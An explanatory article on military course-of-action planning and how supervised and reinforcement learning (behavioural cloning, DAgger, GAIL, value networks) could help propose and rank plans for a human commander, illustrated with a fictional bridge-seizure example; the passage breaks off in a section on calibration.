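# Combining reinforcement learning and supervised learning to evaluate and select military courses of action

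## Courses of action and the two kinds of learning

A course of action (COA) is one candidate plan for accomplishing a military mission. A planning staff usually develops several, predicts how each would fare against the enemy, and recommends one to a commander, who decides. Researchers have built experimental software that does parts of this work, and some of it learns from both the recorded choices of experts and a very large number of simulated battles. One trained component, the policy network, proposes actions. Another, the value network, predicts how they will turn out, and the candidate plans are ranked for the commander by these predictions. Such software is a decision-support system, meaning that it informs or recommends a decision that a person is supposed to make. Armies already carry out this planning procedure by hand, and the manual version has its own weaknesses, both in how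 staffs predict outcomes and in how they turn those predictions into a ranking.

Take a battalion that has to seize a bridge, intact, by the next morning. One enemy company defends the bridge and a second waits in reserve a few kilometres behind. The staff has three plans. The road plan sends three companies straight down the main road behind artillery fire. The ford plan takes them across the river upstream, to attack the defenders from the far bank. The helicopter plan lands one company behind the bridge while the other two pin the defenders from the front. (The battalion and all its figures are fictional.)

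### From mission to order

The US Army's military decision-making process has seven steps: receiving the mission, mission analysis, course of action (COA) development, COA analysis, COA comparison, COA approval, and producing and handing over orders. *Military Decision-Making Process* (Kuczynski, 2023) identifies field manual FM 5-0 (May 2022) as the doctrine behind it. The steps are sequential on paper but overlap in a division at war. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (U.S. Army, 2026) describes how, in large-scale combat operations, a daily round of meetings repeats them. An update briefing serves as a short mission analysis, a working group develops COAs, and another briefing supports approval.

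A COA is much less detailed than an order. The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), a reference guide for staffs, defines it as "a broad potential solution to an identified problem". It has a decisive operation, which directly accomplishes the mission, and shaping operations, which create the conditions for the decisive operation. In the ford plan, the attack from the far bank is the decisive operation. The shaping operations are artillery fire and a feint along the road, to keep the defenders facing the wrong way. The staff describes the COA in a short written statement and a sketch map. It also marks decision points, where the commander will have to make a choice during the fight, such as whether to send the second company through the ford if the river is rising.

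Planners judge whether the force is big enough by comparing force ratios with a table of historical minimums: 3 to 1 for a deliberate attack, 2.5 to 1 for a hasty attack, and 18 to 1 for the lead element of a penetration. Three companies against one meet the minimum for a deliberate attack. The ratio falls to 3 to 2 once the enemy reserve arrives, so each bridge plan must include a way to deal with the reserve.

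Plans then have to pass five screening criteria, which the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process*, a handbook, defines roughly as follows:

- Feasible: the unit can do it with the time, space and resources it has.
- Acceptable: the advantage gained justifies the cost and risk.
- Suitable: it accomplishes the mission within the commander's intent and guidance.
- Distinguishable: it differs significantly from the other plans.
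- Complete: it shows how the decisive, shaping and sustaining (supply and support) operations lead to success, and which tasks and conditions that takes.

Fog that grounds the aircraft makes the helicopter plan infeasible. A plan to destroy the bridge by shelling is unsuitable because the commander wants to use the bridge. A second road plan with two companies swapped is not distinguishable from the first.

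Staffs often cheat on the distinguishability test. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025), a retired major who has taught the process, complains of staffs that produce the plan their commander already wants "with two throwaways". He thinks this is wasteful, because a sound plan that loses the comparison can still become the fallback or the basis of a believable deception. It also spoils the comparison, because ranking one serious plan above two dummies gives a commander no information, whether officers or software do the ranking.

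### The staff wargame

A staff usually analyses a COA by wargaming it. The staff gathers round a map and plays the plan in turns, each with an action, a reaction and a counteraction. The intelligence officer plays the enemy commander and tries to win. In one turn of the ford plan, for example, the lead company starts to cross, the intelligence officer sends the enemy reserve towards the ford, and the battalion fires artillery at the reserve's route. The officer leading the game then rules on what happened.

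The predicted casualties come from that ruling, which is rough. According to the U.S. Army guide, the most common aid is a calculator for the "correlation of forces and means", which takes each side's combat power and estimates relative strength and losses. The leader adjusts the result for morale and conditions. Without a calculator, the leader relies on experience alone.

Some of the war game's rules guard against wishful thinking. Officers must not defend a plan because they wrote it, and must not compare it with the other plans until the next step. The guide also advises playing each friendly plan against several different enemy plans "if time allows", but often there isn't enough time. It lists computer simulation as a source of quantitative data, though many staffs lack the tools and expertise to use it. A machine could play the ford plan ten thousand times overnight, which is much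 of the attraction of the learned systems. But if its model of combat is wrong, all those plays may be less useful than a single one by officers who know the ground.

### The decision matrix

The staff needs evaluation criteria to compare the plans. In the Marine Corps University's *4-58 COA Eval Criteria*, a training script, a commander asks for tempo, risk, logistic supportability, political considerations, effect on the enemy's centres of gravity and potential friendly casualties. A decision matrix compares the plans on such criteria, and the commander can give some of them more weight. Here is one for the bridge, with casualties counting double. The figures in brackets are ranks, with 1 being best.

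| Criterion | Weight | Road | Ford | Helicopter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to seize the bridge | 1 | 4 (1) | 12 (3) | 5 (2) |
| Friendly casualties | 2 | 60 (3) | 20 (1) | 22 (2) |
| Fuel, thousand litres | 1 | 10 (1) | 20 (2) | 30 (3) |
| Sum of ranks, no weights (lowest wins) | | **5** | 6 | 7 |
| Sum of ranks, weighted (lowest wins) | | 8 | **7** | 9 |
| Relative values, weighted (highest wins) | | 200 | 250 | **277.5** |

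The last row uses a method that the Army guide calls relative value. On each criterion, the worst plan scores 0, the best scores 100, and the rest score in proportion between them. The helicopter plan scores 100 × (12 − 5) / (12 − 4) = 87.5 for time, 100 × (60 − 22) / (60 − 20) = 95 for casualties, and 0 for fuel. The casualties score counts twice.

So the same predictions produce three different winners. Ranks discard the size of the differences, so going from 20 casualties to 22 counts against a plan as much as going from 22 to 60. The guide warns that this kind of scoring can end with "one gallon of fuel equal to one casualty". Relative values keep the sizes, but they depend on which plans are in the set. If a hopeless fourth plan is added with 200 casualties and middling time and fuel, the casualty scale stretches so far that 60 scores nearly as well as 20. The road plan's total then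 rises to about 356, ahead of the helicopter plan at about 285, so adding a hopeless plan can unintentionally decide the ranking.

The weights given to the criteria are also uncertain. Captain Jonathan Schropfer, writing in Army Chemical Review (2016), calls improper weighting a common mistake and gives an example in which two plans tie at 3 points each and the lower total wins. Doubling the more important criterion gives plan A the win by 4 to 5, but mistakenly doubling the less important one gives plan B the win by the same margin. Even a correctly applied weight is someone's opinion. Brender wants risks to the mission weighted above risks to the force but leaves the planner to decide by how much. According to the Army guide, there is no best way to score plans, and the matrix is a starting point for discussion between commander and staff. The commander can then choose a plan, change one,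 or reject them all and send the staff back to COA development.

### Learning from examples and learning from results

The matrix combines predictions, such as hours and casualties, with weights that express how much the commander cares about each. A learned system also has both, and keeping them separate makes it easier to see what can go wrong.

Supervised learning trains a model on examples labeled with the right answer. For planning, an example might pair a situation an expert faced with the action they took. Suppose an army has records of many exercises at defended river crossings, and in 60% of the cases that resemble the bridge, the officer first sent scouts to look for a ford. A model trained on those records should give scouting for a ford a probability of about 0.6. This probability doesn't measure whether scouting helped, because the "right answer" in such data is only what the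 expert did. A model can be trained to predict outcomes instead if the examples pair situations with how the battle ended.

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns by trial and error, without being given the correct answers. It acts in an environment, which in this field is nearly always a computer simulation, and receives numbers that measure how good the results were. It gradually shifts towards actions that earn a higher total. Each of the standard RL terms has a counterpart in the bridge example.

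The state is the situation at one moment, including each unit's position and strength, the time, the river level, and the position of the enemy reserve. In a real fight, the agent would see only part of this. An action is something the agent can choose in that state, such as sending a company to the ford, firing on the road, or waiting. A COA is normally a sequence of actions that can be changed as the enemy responds.

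A policy, written π(a | s), is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each state. At dusk, with the enemy reserve still in place, a policy might give 0.7 to using the ford, 0.2 to using the road and 0.1 to waiting.

The reward is the number that the agent receives after an action. If the designers set it at +100 for taking the bridge and −1 for each friendly casualty, they have decided that the bridge is worth a hundred casualties and that fuel does not matter. Like the weights in the matrix, the reward determines how much each factor counts, but the designers set it earlier and it is less visible to the commander.

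What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards usually counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + … = Σ γᵏ rₜ₊ₖ₊₁, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

Here rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at time t, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, delay does not reduce the return. In this example, each step is an hour and, for simplicity, all of a plan's casualties fall in its last hour. The undiscounted returns are then 100 − 60 = 40 for the road plan, 80 for the ford plan and 78 for the helicopter plan, so the ford plan is slightly ahead. With γ = 0.95, the ford plan's reward, which arrives in the twelfth hour, shrinks to 0.95¹¹ × 80, or about 46. The helicopter plan's return falls only to 0.95⁴ × 78, or about 64, which puts it first, and the road plan's falls to 34. The predictions about the battle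 are the same in both cases. The ranking changes because γ, which engineers often choose to keep training stable, in effect sets how much the commander minds waiting.

The value of a state is the average return an agent can expect from it when following a given policy: V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s], where E is the average over all possible continuations. Suppose the lead company is across the ford and the enemy reserve has not moved. If 80% of continuations end with a return of 80, and the other 20% fail with 40 casualties and a return of −40, then, ignoring discounting, the value of that state is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × (−40) = 56. The same position would have a lower value under a worse policy or against a more skilled enemy.

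Supervised learning and reinforcement learning (RL) can each partly make up for a weakness in the other. A model trained to copy experts has little guidance in situations their records don't cover. An RL agent that starts with no knowledge needs an enormous number of simulated battles to learn things any junior officer already knows. Researchers are therefore interested in combining the two, as AlphaGo did for the board game Go.

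### Hand-coded planners and language models

Automated military planning predates its use of reinforcement learning or supervised learning. CADET, the Course of Action Display and Evaluation Tool, began in 1996 at the Carnegie Group, a company in Pittsburgh, with funding from the US Army and later from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its developers wrote its knowledge by hand. An officer entered the units, the main activities and a digital map. The program then broke each task into subtasks from a stored library, assigned units and times, found routes, and estimated losses and fuel. Further rules supplied the enemy's likely reaction and a friendly counteraction, much as in the staff wargame. In one blind test, nine serving officers graded detailed plans for five scenarios. Teams of officers had taken about 16 person-hours to produce each of their plans, while CADET took under two minutes,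 plus about 20 minutes of review and editing by a retired officer. The average grades were statistically indistinguishable. The result is impressive evidence of saved labour, but the judges graded planning documents, and their grades do not show whether the plans would succeed in battle. CADET's successor RAID, a DARPA programme that started in 2004, went beyond filling in the details of a plan and predicted what the enemy would do.

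The limits of hand-coding pushed developers towards learning. In *A Review of Intelligent Decision Support Systems for Land Tactical Planning*, written for the Australian defence department, Coombs shortlisted 110 reports from 260 publications dated 1981 to 2019. He found research prototypes that generated both sides' COAs, including RAID, but no off-the-shelf military product that did so. He says hand-built knowledge is costly to write and maintain, hard to extract from experts, and useless outside a well-defined problem. He lists about as many problems with machine learning, which needs large, clean datasets, is brittle, can be gamed by adversaries, and produces results that are hard to explain. Learning replaces the problem of writing rules with that of finding data and a simulation good enough to learn from.

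The newest planners are built on large language models, neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given a description of the bridge, the river and the enemy, such a model writes a plan in words. COA-GPT, a US Army research prototype, works this way. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticism of one type of military AI often fails to apply to another. Language-model planners and planners trained on simulated battles are a good example. The two are easy to confuse because developers also train language models with supervised learning and then with RL. But the rewards for language models mostly come from people's ratings of answers or from problems with checkable solutions, and seldom from how a simulated battle ended.

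A language model asked which bridge plan is best will give an answer and a paragraph of reasons, but its ranking is not based on estimated returns unless another program simulates the plans. A value network gives an estimated return, such as 56, but no reasons. Designers can combine the two. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System for Military Operations*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose using a language model to interpret the operational plan during mission analysis and separate wargaming models, matched to the level of command, to develop COAs. Their system is still a design on paper, and they acknowledge that secrecy makes it hard to tell how mature the systems under development are.

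## Policy networks: learning from experts which actions to propose

A policy network is a neural network that computes a policy, π(a | s), from a description of the present situation. The notation π_θ(a | s) adds a subscript θ for the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that training changes. The network first gives every action a raw score z. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

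π_θ(a | s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b), summed over all available actions b

Developers usually block impossible actions before this step. *Mirror Mode in Fire Emblem* (Smid, van der Putten and Plaat, 2025) did this in a simplified version of a Nintendo strategy game by hiding map squares that a unit could not reach and targets that it could not attack.

The network's output covers only the next action, so the software builds a course of action as a sequence, one step at a time. It picks one of the available actions, runs a combat simulation to get the resulting situation, gives that situation to the network and repeats. If the software draws actions at random in proportion to their probabilities, each run can produce a different sequence, so a few hundred runs supply a pool of candidates. Any one long sequence is improbable, even when every step is the most probable action. For example, ten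 decisions with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of about 0.11.

The language-model planner COA-GPT (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) gives each unit one command at the start, which the unit follows until the battle ends or a new plan arrives. A policy network instead chooses again at every step, so its probabilities can change if, for example, a river rises during the battle. However, a staff can brief a list of commands more easily than a policy network with millions of weights.

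### Behavioural cloning

The simplest way to train a policy network is behavioural cloning, which is supervised learning on expert demonstrations, the recorded pairs of situation and action. AlphaGo's developers trained its first policy network this way, on human games. The usual loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the cross-entropy, which *The Blindfolded Controller* (2026) gives as

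L(θ) = − Σ log π_θ(a | s), summed over the recorded pairs of situation s and action a

A pair adds nothing to the loss if the network gave the expert's action a probability of 1, and it adds more as that probability falls.

Suppose that, early in training, the network gives the road a probability of 0.5, the ford 0.3 and waiting 0.2, and the record shows the officer chose the ford. The loss on this pair is −ln 0.3, or 1.20. The slope of the loss with respect to each action's score is that action's probability, with 1 subtracted for the action the expert took. The slopes are therefore 0.5 for the road, −0.7 for the ford and 0.2 for waiting. Training moves each score in the direction opposite to its slope, so with a step size of 1, the ford's score rises by 0.7, while the road's falls by 0.5 and waiting's by 0.2. The softmax then gives 0.564 for the ford, 0.283 for the road and 0.153 for waiting,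 and the loss drops to 0.57.

A real update changes the weights that produce the scores, takes a much smaller step and averages over many pairs. Because the same weights serve every situation, the update also makes fords more probable at other rivers at dusk. Developers use a network instead of a lookup table because it generalizes in this way, but this also lets one bad example affect other situations.

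When officers disagree, the loss is lowest if the probabilities match the share of officers who chose each action, like the 0.6 for scouting. Matching these shares is better than averaging the officers' choices, because the point halfway between two fords may be in deep water. But if a tenth of the officers made the same mistake, a well-trained clone will propose it about a tenth of the time.

### How small errors compound

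Suppose a clone chooses wrongly in 1% of its decisions. If the errors are independent, a run of 100 decisions is free of error with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. But one error usually leads to others. Say the clone sends the lead company to the wrong ford and splits the battalion between two banks. Every officer in the records kept the companies together, so the records contain no example of how to reunite them. The 1% error rate applies to situations like those the experts faced. In this one the rate might be 20%, and the next mistake takes the clone further from anything it has seen. The gap between the situations in training and those in use is called distribution shift, and here the clone's own actions create it.

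Ross and Bagnell put a limit on the damage. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost over T decisions, each of which costs between 0 and 1. The expert's policy is π*, and ε is the clone's error rate in the situations the expert meets. T is squared because the clone has T chances to leave the expert's path, and after that up to T decisions may go wrong. With ε at 0.001, the extra cost is at most 10 over 100 decisions and at most 40 over 200. With ε at 0.01, the limit for 100 decisions is 100, which is also the highest possible cost, so the guarantee is uninformative. These are worst cases, but Ross and colleagues point to problems in which the cost does grow with T².

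More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. When Ross and colleagues cloned a person's steering in a kart-racing game, extra laps brought no improvement because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so the clone had no examples of how to get free once it was pressed against one, and it often got stuck there.

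### Asking the expert again

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It begins with ordinary cloning. The clone then acts on its own while the software records the situations it gets into, and the expert says what to do in each. Developers add these answers to the data, train a new clone on all of it, and repeat. After 15 rounds in the racing game, the kart no longer fell off the track. With an earlier iterative method, it still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

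DAgger's guarantee has one T where cloning has two:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + a constant

Here ε_N is an error rate over the situations the learners reached during training, and u is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u at 3, ε_N at 0.001 and 100 decisions, the middle term is 0.3. Doubling the horizon doubles this term but quadruples the penalty for cloning.

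DAgger's guarantee depends heavily on u. If a company is at the wrong ford, an expert who takes over may lose only an hour, and u is small. If the wrong action gave the enemy time to blow up the bridge, taking over achieves nothing, and u is large. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case u grows with T, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than cloning's. Military operations contain many irreversible steps, so it seems risky to assume that u stays small.

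*The Blindfolded Controller* stresses that DAgger also needs an expert who can answer for any situation, which a recording cannot do. The kart experiment used about 1,000 data points in each of 20 rounds. An officer who spent a minute on each of 20,000 situations would need about 333 hours, much of it on positions that no competent commander would have reached. The expert in *Super Mario Bros.* was a planning program, so the experiment was not limited by a person's time.

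Later theory is more favorable to plain cloning. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyze how many demonstrations a learner needs, instead of taking its error rate as given. They prove that with the cross-entropy loss, the learner's shortfall against the expert can be limited to linear growth in the horizon, and that asking the expert again then brings no general advantage. This result requires an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation and applies the same rule throughout, and a network that can represent that rule exactly. A group of officers is unlikely to satisfy these conditions. For experts whose choices vary, they find that the shortfall again grows quadratically unless mistakes are recoverable. Their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game fit the more favorable result, but the experts were policies trained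 by RL, which behave far more regularly than people.

How quickly a learner's errors compound also depends on the type of action. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) summarises earlier work in which errors compound more mildly when the learner picks from a list. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with continuous actions, such as speeds and bearings, errors can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in a stable system. A planning network that chooses "second company to the ford" is therefore less prone to compounding errors than one that steers vehicles.

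### What can serve as a military demonstration

AlphaStar, the program that reached the top competitive level in the computer game *StarCraft II*, learned partly from hundreds of thousands of expert replays, according to *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021). Each replay was a complete machine-readable record of a game under the same rules. Armies have several substitutes for such records, but all are worse.

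Exercise logs come closest to the data needed, since they can show real units, positions and orders. But exercises that repeat a standard scenario in a training area with one river produce very similar records. Logs also tend to omit the reasons for a decision. If an officer takes the ford because a farmer has warned him about mines on the road, but the log shows only an empty road and a detour, a network trained to imitate him may learn to avoid empty roads.

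Shao's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, uses the term "hidden confounder" for such a missing variable, which influences both the action and the outcome but does not appear in the data. In his example, airline ticket prices and sales both rise during the holidays, so a model trained without data on the season may wrongly predict that raising prices increases sales. More data of the same kind would only reinforce the error. Shao's imitation method gives the policy the history of events as input, since it may contain information about the missing variable, and then tries to separate the expert's reasons from noise. The method relies on assumptions about the noise that a military log may not satisfy. Recording why officers acted would be a more direct remedy, if they had time to explain.

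Wargames let a staff explore situations that exercises never reach, and someone can stop the game to ask a player the reason for a move. However, Goecks and colleagues describe wargames as largely manual, with physical maps, markers and spreadsheets, so somebody has to turn the moves into data. Players also adapt to the rules of the game. An officer who knows that the casualty table favours artillery will use a lot of it, and a policy cloned from that officer's moves will copy the habit without the table that explains it.

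Historical battles provide decisions made in real combat, but each battle happened only once, and historians often have to reconstruct what the commander knew at the time. The weapons and doctrine may also be out of date. Records from before small drones became common could teach a network to mass vehicles at the riverbank, where a drone would now find them. Updating a cloned network for a new doctrine takes new demonstrations, which may not exist until somebody has fought under that doctrine, whereas a staff can amend a written doctrine in an afternoon.

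The easiest expert demonstration to obtain is the leader's own draft plan. *AGAMOTTO* (2026), a proposed system for evaluating tactical plans, uses this draft as its only expert example. The draft fits the mission at hand, but it is a forecast made before the enemy has acted.

Experts also make mistakes, and the theory of cloning does not guarantee that the learner will avoid them. The guarantees of Foster and colleagues compare the learner with the expert, without assuming that the expert is good. Training only on demonstrations that ended in victory helps only partly, because it keeps some rash plans that succeeded and discards some sound ones that failed.

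Developers can create more examples from a small set of records. Smid and colleagues flipped their game map along each axis and along both, which gave them four examples for every recorded move. Flipping the bridge map would produce examples with the defenders on the west bank as well as the east, but it would not add any new tactical ideas.

### One demonstration in *StarCraft II*

An expert demonstration can also guide RL without the agent copying it. Waytowich, Hare and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration*, tested this at the US Army Research Laboratory. Their scenario, TigerClaw, is a modified *StarCraft II* map on which a Blue force must cross a dry riverbed and destroy a Red force. The agent gained 10 points for a crossing and for each Red unit destroyed, and lost 10 for a retreat and for each Blue unit lost.

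An RL agent that starts untrained rarely completes a whole battle successfully by chance. Waytowich and colleagues therefore recorded one battle played by a person and let the agent take over near its end, on average after 95% of the person's actions, when only a few Red units remained. Each time the agent had finished at least 50 battles with a score similar to the person's, the software moved the average takeover point back towards the beginning by 20% of the recording. This method automatically turns a single demonstration into a curriculum, a series of increasingly difficult tasks.

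The baseline was the same RL algorithm playing every battle from the start. Waytowich and colleagues trained two versions of each agent, one given an image of the battlefield, including the terrain, and one given only 287 numbers about the units and the game. Each agent trained for over 70 million time steps, or around 112,000 simulated battles, against a scripted opponent, and then fought 100 test battles. The score in the last column below is 10 points for each Red unit lost minus 10 for each Blue unit lost.

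| | Blue units lost | Red units lost | Points from losses alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstration | 2.80 | 17.00 | 142 |
| Curriculum, with image | 2.94 | 13.17 | 102 |
| Curriculum, numbers only | 10.66 | 13.08 | 24 |
| Ordinary RL, with image | 13.57 | 15.02 | 15 |
| Ordinary RL, numbers only | 11.22 | 12.33 | 11 |

The demonstration cut Blue's losses from about 14 units to 3 when the agent had the image, but helped only slightly when it didn't. Waytowich and colleagues suspect that an agent needs to see the terrain to follow the person's approach, but they had not yet tested this.

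They also claim that the curriculum agent matched the human expert, but this is true only of Blue's losses. The expert destroyed all 17 Red units that Goecks and Waytowich list for the scenario, while the agent destroyed all but about four. According to the paper's text, Red lost more units with the curriculum than with ordinary RL, but in the table, for agents with images, Red's losses were 13.17 with the curriculum and 15.02 with ordinary RL.

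The agent also did not fight like the person. Its aircraft travelled about three and a half times as far and its tanks nearly four times as far, which the reward did not penalise because it ignored fuel. So the reward determined what the agent learned in the situations that the demonstration led it to practise.

The study had no cloned agent for comparison, so it does not show how well cloning would have done with the same recording. All the test battles used the training scenario and the same kind of scripted opponent, so they do not show whether the agent could cope with a new scenario or opponent. The method also needs a simulator that can replay a battle to any chosen point. Waytowich and colleagues report that if the score required to move on is too high, the agent can get stuck at one stage and never reach the beginning of the battle.

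### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Waytowich and colleagues had to write a reward by hand. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) derives one from the demonstrations instead. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, train two networks against each other. The discriminator looks at a situation and an action and estimates the probability D(s, a) that the pair came from the learner, as opposed to the expert. The policy network tries to behave so that the discriminator cannot tell. The objective is

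min over π, max over D: E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_π*[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

E_π is an average over the learner's behaviour, and E_π* is an average over the expert's. H(π) measures how varied the policy's choices are, and λ sets how strongly training rewards that variety.

In each round, the current policy runs in the simulator, the discriminator trains on the new pairs alongside the expert's, and an RL algorithm adjusts the policy to minimise log D. If D is 0.9 for waiting at dusk and 0.2 for the ford, their log values are ln 0.9 = −0.11 and ln 0.2 = −1.61, so the policy shifts towards the ford. When the learner and expert behave identically, the discriminator's best output is 0.5 for every pair.

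GAIL in effect trains the learner to reach each combination of situation and action as often as the expert does. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates this formulation in a study of how opponents can exploit imitated policies. Matching these frequencies addresses compounding error more directly than cloning does. If a policy strays to the wrong ford, it enters situations the expert never visited. The discriminator distinguishes these from the expert's situations and gives them a low reward, so RL trains the policy to avoid them or to get back.

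Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with cloning on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations of about 50 decisions each. On the hardest task, a walking humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one task, reaching with a robot arm. GAIL can save expert data, but it took about as many simulated steps as training the expert by RL had taken. Ho and Ermon suggest starting from a cloned policy to shorten training. Their experts were trained programs, so the results are weak evidence of how well either method imitates people.

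The evidence on imitating people is more mixed. Smid and colleagues combined cloning, GAIL and RL to imitate individual players of their strategy game. The program reproduced defensive behaviour well, and players recognised their own retreats, but it did not reproduce their attacks. *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026), which used both human demonstrations and trained policies, had similarly uneven results. When the task was to gather, imitation seemed to concentrate on the long period in which the robots stood still. When the task was to spread out, it barely improved on random starting policies. A demonstration of the bridge attack might contain eleven hours of waiting and moving and one hour of fighting, so a method that matches how often each behaviour occurs could reproduce the waiting and miss the assault.

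GAIL's objective also contains no term for taking the bridge or for casualties. As *AGAMOTTO* points out, GAIL imitates the actions in the leader's plan without reference to the mission's purpose, so a policy can score well by closely copying a bad plan.

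## Value networks: predicting outcomes and ranking plans

A policy network can propose the ford plan without estimating how the attack would end. A value network makes that estimate, as AlphaGo's did for positions in Go. It takes a description of a situation s and outputs one number, V_φ(s), its prediction of the return from that situation onwards, where φ is the network's adjustable weights.

### Two training targets

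Training a value network works like supervised learning. Each example pairs a situation with a number y, called the target, and training tries to make the squared error small:

L(φ) = (V_φ(s) − y)², averaged over the situations in the training data

The most direct target is the final result. The software plays a simulated battle to the end and uses the return from time t onwards as the target for the situation at time t:

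y = Gₜ

The alternative is a one-step bootstrapped estimate. The software plays a single step, takes the reward for it, and lets the network itself estimate the rest:

y = rₜ₊₁ + γ V_φ(sₜ₊₁)

This calculation uses the rewards from the bridge example, +100 for taking the bridge and −1 per casualty, with γ = 1. The lead company has crossed the ford, and the half-trained network gives this position a value of 40. In the next simulated hour the battalion has 2 casualties, and the network gives the new position a value of 60. The bootstrapped target is −2 + 60 = 58. The battalion later takes the bridge with 18 more casualties, so the final-result target is 100 − 20 = 80. If a training step closes a tenth of the gap between the estimate and the target, the estimate moves from 40 to 41.8 with the bootstrapped target and to 44 with the final result.

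Final results are unbiased but noisy training targets. In the earlier example, 80% of battles from this position returned 80 and the other 20% returned −40. The position's value is 56, but the targets have a standard deviation of 48, so the network has to average over many battles to get close to 56.

Bootstrapped targets usually vary less because the network's estimate replaces most of the luck, and the software can compute them before the battle ends. But they inherit the network's mistakes. If the network overrates every position on the far bank by 20 points, the targets for crossing the river are also about 20 points too high, however many battles the software plays. The error goes away only as corrections spread back from the end of the battle, where the targets are actual results.

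Many systems compromise by using several real rewards before the estimate. *SkyNet* (2026), which describes a planning program for games with hidden information, trains its value output on such n-step returns:

y = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿ V_φ(sₜ₊ₙ)

If a battle lasts twelve hours and each step is one hour, then for the opening position n = 1 gives the one-step target and n = 12 gives the final result.

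### What a value of 56 means

A value always depends on a reward, a simulation, an assumed enemy and an assumed policy for later actions. Changing any of these changes the 56.

If each casualty subtracts 3 points instead of 1, a success from this position is worth 100 − 60 = 40 and a failure −120, so the value drops from 56 to 8 even though the simulated battles are the same. With the original reward, if a quicker enemy commander cuts the share of successes from 80% to 50%, the value is 20. A simulation that leaves out the river's current will make the crossing look easier and raise the value.

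The forecast also depends on how the battle continues from the position, which is easier to overlook. The network learns what a position is worth to the policy that played the training battles. If that policy always attacks straight from the ford, but the battalion commander intends to wait on the far bank until dawn, the 56 is a forecast for the immediate attack and not for the commander's plan.

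The battalion in that example has an 80% chance of taking the bridge, so the value of 56 is not its percentage chance of victory. A position from which the battalion is certain to take the bridge with exactly 44 casualties also has a value of 56, but many commanders would treat the two positions very differently. If the designers set the reward at 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, without discounting, the value becomes the probability of winning, but only in the simulation and against the simulated enemy.

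A value doesn't express the commander's preference either, unless the commander agrees with the designers that a bridge is worth a hundred casualties. It also gives little information about how the enemy sees the outcome. In *SkyNet*, the network predicts one player's return, and the program doesn't treat the other players' returns as the negative of it. The same caution makes sense for the bridge, because a defender ordered to delay the battalion until noon and then withdraw may count the battle a success even though the bridge is lost.

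### Action values and a readable table

All three bridge plans start from the same situation, so a value network gives them the same value. To rank them, the software can simulate each plan for a few hours and use the network to evaluate the resulting situation, or simulate each plan to the end many times and average the results. It can also use a network trained to predict action values. An action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in situation s and following the policy after that.

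Q-learning is a standard way to learn action values. After each action it makes this adjustment:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)], with the maximum taken over all actions b available in the next situation s′

The learning rate α sets the step size, and the rest of the formula is the bootstrapped target again, using the next action with the highest estimated value. A deep Q-network computes Q with a neural network.

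An experiment published in an Indian defence journal in 2024 turned a deep Q-network into a table that a person can read. In its deliberately small problem, a target needs between 10 and 50 points of damage, and the agent picks one of seven fictional weapons at a time until the damage reaches that total. Each weapon does a random amount of damage within its own distribution. The agent loses 1 point of reward for each weapon it uses and each point of excess damage. In one trial run, a target needing 32 points took hits of 3, 1 and 40, so the agent used three weapons and exceeded the requirement by 12 points, for a return of −15.

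The state consists only of the damage still required, from 0 to 50. With seven actions for each of these 51 situations, there are 357 action values, which ordinary Q-learning stored directly. For the deep Q-network, the experimenter ran every situation through the trained network and charted the weapon with the highest value. Anyone can check this chart using common sense, because the agent should choose the weakest weapon when 1 point of damage remains and the strongest when 50 remain. The network's choices followed this pattern much better than those of the ordinary Q-learner. Over 3,000 test problems, the network averaged −3.4, against −8.4 for ordinary Q-learning and −15.2 for random choice. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that trains a policy and a value estimate together, averaged −4.9. More than tripling the training barely changed the average scores of the two leading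 agents.

Inspecting this table is about as complete a check of a value function as possible, because the table covers every situation the agent can meet. The check is feasible only because a single number describes each situation. Three companies on a map of 100 squares can be arranged in a million ways, and adding two enemy companies raises this to ten billion, without counting strength or time of day. For the bridge, a staff could at most inspect slices of the value function, such as how the preferred action changes as the river rises and everything else stays fixed. Inspecting the table also can't show whether the damage figures were right.

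### Calibration

If a network gives 70% to each of 200 situations, about 140 of them should end in a win. van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the general condition as

f(X) = E[Y | f(X)]

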